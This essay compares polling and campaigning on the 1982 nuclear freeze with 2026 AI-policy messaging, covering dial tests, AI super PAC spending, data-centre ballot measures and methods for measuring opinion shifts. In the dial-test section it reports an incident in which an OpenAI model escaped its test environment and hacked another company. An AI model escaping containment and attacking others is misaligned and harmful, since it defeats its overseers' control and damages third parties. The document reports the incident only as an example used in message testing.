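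Support for a mutual freeze stayed at about 70% even though much of it was conditional. According to Kohut, 61% of the public would not favour a freeze if it meant that the Soviet Union kept a nuclear advantage, and 60% didn't trust the Soviets to keep their side of the bargain. The CBS/Times poll found much the same. If about 70% supported a mutual freeze, at least 31% of the public must have supported it but would not have favoured one that left the Soviets ahead. Opponents told these people for more than a year that the Soviets were ahead, but most of them either didn't believe it or didn't think a mutual, verifiable freeze would leave the Soviets ahead.

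Supporters raised the Russian question themselves, which may have helped. Many Californians who voted yes had heard the objection and a reply to it, so their votes are better evidence of considered support than a yes answer in a poll. But voting yes didn't require them to give anything up, which was the Heritage Foundation's complaint about the ballots. Proposition 12 had no direct cost to the state, and its only direct result was a letter.

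### The charge that Moscow was behind the movement

Reagan also suggested that the adversary was influencing the freeze movement itself, a claim that pollsters' questions about advantage and cheating don't cover. In October 1982 he said that some of the people inspiring the movement wanted to weaken America and were manipulating the many sincere ones. After the election, a reporter at a press conference asked him for evidence. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, he said that the Soviet Union saw an advantage in a freeze because it was ahead, and that there was no question about "foreign agents" sent to help instigate the big demonstrations.

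Forsberg, whose proposal had started the campaign, answered him in the same article. She thought his main source was an October Reader's Digest article, in which she found only three specific allegations.

- The article said that the campaign held its founding meeting a month after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had mentioned a freeze in a speech. Forsberg replied that the campaign had published its proposal nearly a year before that speech, and that no official Soviet statement had ever endorsed so comprehensive a freeze.
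- Two Soviet citizens had attended the 1981 conference. They were there to say publicly how Moscow might respond, she said, and they were unenthusiastic and urged the United States to ratify SALT II instead.
- An activist had gone to the first meeting of a pro-Soviet group, the US Peace Council. He stayed two hours, to make sure that his own organisation was not involved.

She also pointed out that Reagan hadn't actually claimed that the Soviets had succeeded in infiltrating the campaign.

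The charge still had some success. Besides the 39% who agreed that Communists had duped the movement's leaders, TIME's December poll by Yankelovich, Skelly & White found that 54% thought the movement mostly involved people who had often protested before, and only 32% saw it as a genuine grass-roots drive. That last figure had been 38% in June, a fall only slightly larger than the margin of error. Nobody had asked about duping before Reagan made the charge, so the poll can't show how many people he persuaded, and some conservatives would have believed it anyway.

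Between October and December, the share who thought the United States had enough nuclear weapons fell from 71% to 59%, and the share who thought the defence budget could safely be cut fell from 66% to 56%. Reagan was winning the argument about weapons in general, but not because people trusted him more. Over the same two months, the share who saw him as providing "real leadership" fell from 36% to 30%, and the share confident that he could deal effectively with the Soviet Union fell from 30% to 25%.

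TIME credited Reagan with reshaping opinion, but the 71% may have been a temporary high and the 59% a return to normal. The freeze campaign was on television in October, telling people that both sides had enough bombs, and was no longer on in December. Testing this explanation would require readings from before the campaign and from several months after it. Since support for the freeze was still about 72% the following May, many people must have become less sure that America had enough weapons without giving up on a mutual halt. Likewise, if both the 39% and the 72% held in the same month, at least 11% of the public believed that the movement's leaders were dupes and still supported the freeze.

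Some of Reagan's allies targeted Congress instead of trying to win the public argument. The Counter Freeze Committee wrote that its strategy was to "get beyond the issue and arguments" and go after the freeze legislation. Three days before a House vote in March 1983, it sent every member of Congress documents that it said proved illegal lobbying, and then telephoned undecided members, according to papers in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze (1 of 16)*. The committee took credit for stopping the freeze that month, but the House passed an amended freeze resolution in May.

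### Testing messages on AI risk

Campaigners on AI have been trying out their arguments in dial tests, in which people in a focus group turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, reports two rounds of these tests, in late July and mid-August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The firm wanted to know which arguments would win support for safety rules.

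The first script began with familiar concerns, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then warned of future catastrophes and cited the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked another company. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the account had "a sizable persuasive effect" and made the future dangers seem plausible to people who had dismissed them as scaremongering.

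China came up mostly among conservatives, who worried more than liberals that other countries would get advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men also made the race argument's central point, that American rules would not bind China. Engagious reports that most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They used the China argument to call for mutual restraint, as many freeze supporters had done with the Soviet Union. Liberals were more likely to doubt compliance at home, and some expected companies to break the rules or the government to enforce them badly.

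These findings are suggestive but weak. Engagious gives no figures, and focus groups are too small and too carefully picked to represent the public. The firm changed several things between rounds, including adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so the Hugging Face story may not explain all of the improvement. The opposing script did badly, but the claims Engagious lists from it are about health, food, the economy, energy and tutoring. Engagious doesn't say whether the script also warned that China would win, or how people reacted if it did. If the script left out that warning, which is the opposition's best argument, the test can't show whether support would last.

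### The 2026 midterms

On election day, Curi (2026) wrote in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the midterms would offer the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race. Super PACs with AI money, which can raise and spend without limit but can't give to candidates, spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future, the industry's fund, wants light regulation, while its main opponent, Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards.

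Very little of that money seems to have paid for arguments about AI, let alone China. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's network funded similar advertisements.

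If industry strategists had thought that hearing about China would turn voters against AI rules, they could have mentioned China in these advertisements. They didn't, which suggests that they doubted it, but there are other possible reasons. The funds wanted to elect friendly legislators and could campaign for them on any popular subject. The safety side also avoided talking about AI, even though polls showed support for its position.

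The China argument did appear in a separate campaign. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (People's Daily Online, 2026) relays a May WIRED investigation, which reported that Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, ran an undisclosed influence operation that spread pro-AI messages and stoked fears about China. People's Daily is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the story. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the same nonprofit later announced advertisements, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, that presented data centres as vital to America's ability to compete in the global AI race.

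Public opinion had been moving against data centres before those advertisements could have had much effect. In Annenberg Public Policy Center polls cited by Inc. Russia, 49% of adults opposed a new data centre nearby in the spring, and 61% did by August. Stan reports that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from a think tank that generally opposes regulation, notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules and approval requirements.

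The race message lost badly in one of the states where Build American AI chose to use it. The advertisements may still have won over some voters, since nobody knows how the measures would have done without them. Also, someone who votes against a data centre because of noise or electricity bills hasn't said whether they would accept a Chinese lead in AI, and may just want the data centre built elsewhere.

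Contests between candidates are even harder to interpret. The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for a New York City congressional seat. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's funds then pulled back. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

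Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Manny Rutinel won a House seat in Colorado after putting his support for state AI laws at the centre of his campaign. But Democrats won control of Congress the same night, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that several Republicans backed by the pro-safeguards side also lost, so a candidate's position on AI may have mattered less than their party.

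Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes the Democratic wins partly to anger over data centres. Democrats had spent money on the subject. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which campaigns ran ads about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. By some estimates, the 2026 ads cost about $60 million. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies, but it fairly points out that candidates test their messages before paying to air them. The ads' most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington, so voters who liked them weren't necessarily voting to slow AI down.

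Republicans are harder to win over to AI restraint, and in July Public First's nonprofit arm announced a $15 million project to persuade them (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Measuring the project's effect would require asking Republicans the same question before and after it, and AP-NORC's September poll provides only the later answer.

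### Telling a lasting shift from ordinary campaign decline

Ballot measures often lose support during a campaign even when no foreign rival is involved. In 1993 Californians turned against Proposition 174, which would have introduced school vouchers, after opponents spent $6 million on advertising. The Los Angeles Times article *Opposition to School Vouchers Rises Sharply* reports that opinion changed within about a month, and that registered voters opposed the measure by 59% to 26% two weeks before the vote. Opposition among likely voters was 66%, so some of the drop in support between an early poll and a result can come from who votes.

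*Who Changes Their Minds?*, a study of polls on California propositions, found that the first poll on a measure was related to the eventual result "only weakly". So even if Proposition 12 had begun at 70%, a finish of 52% would not prove that warnings about the Soviets had worked.

Proposition 15, on the same ballot, offers a rough comparison because it involved no foreign adversary. It would have required Californians to register handguns and capped the number in the state. It lost, doing worse than the freeze, which opponents said would help the Soviet Union. But Proposition 15 also faced stronger organised opposition. The gun industry paid for a large campaign against it, and by mid-October its opponents had raised $3.2 million to its supporters' $1 million, according to Voter's Pipeline. The freeze had few organised opponents, as even the Heritage Foundation admitted. The Washington Post's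 *Gun Control Jammed* (1982) also quotes a gun-control leader's guess that the freeze had drawn attention and liberal money away from Proposition 15.

A better comparison would measure how far support falls for two similar measures, only one of which faces an argument about China. Suppose support for that measure falls from 68% in an early poll to 54% in the vote, while support for the other, with the same spending against it but no argument about a rival country, falls from 64% to 53%. The falls are 14 and 11 points, so the China argument would explain at most three points. Even that difference may be due to chance. Vote counts have no sampling error, but if each early poll interviewed 600 people, each has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the difference between the two falls has a margin of about 5.7. Reducing that margin to 2 points would require about 4,800 people in each poll.

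That comparison can separate the effect of the rival from ordinary decline, but it can't show whether the effect lasts. To find out, pollsters need to ask the same question before the campaign, at its end and some months later. If support falls and then recovers, people were reacting to the advertising, but if it stays down, they have probably changed their minds. National support for the freeze passes this test, with a margin of a few points, though different firms ran the polls and their wording varied.

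Polling on AI doesn't yet allow the same judgement. Annenberg's two polls on data centres show opposition rising before the election. October's ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll put opposition at 72%, compared with Annenberg's 61%, but it came from a different pollster and used different wording, so the gap may not reflect a further rise. Repeating Annenberg's question in 2027 would show whether the opposition had outlasted the campaign. Comparing Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin with similar states that saw fewer advertisements would also help, but pollsters would need to compare changes in opinion rather than levels, because Build American AI chose places where data centres were already controversial.

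None of this would measure support for a slowdown or a pause. To measure that, an advertiser would have to run ads using the China argument to oppose an actual proposal for AI restraint, in some places but not others, while pollsters tracked opinion of the proposal in both. Campaigns could do this fairly cheaply by randomly choosing which television markets see the ads first.
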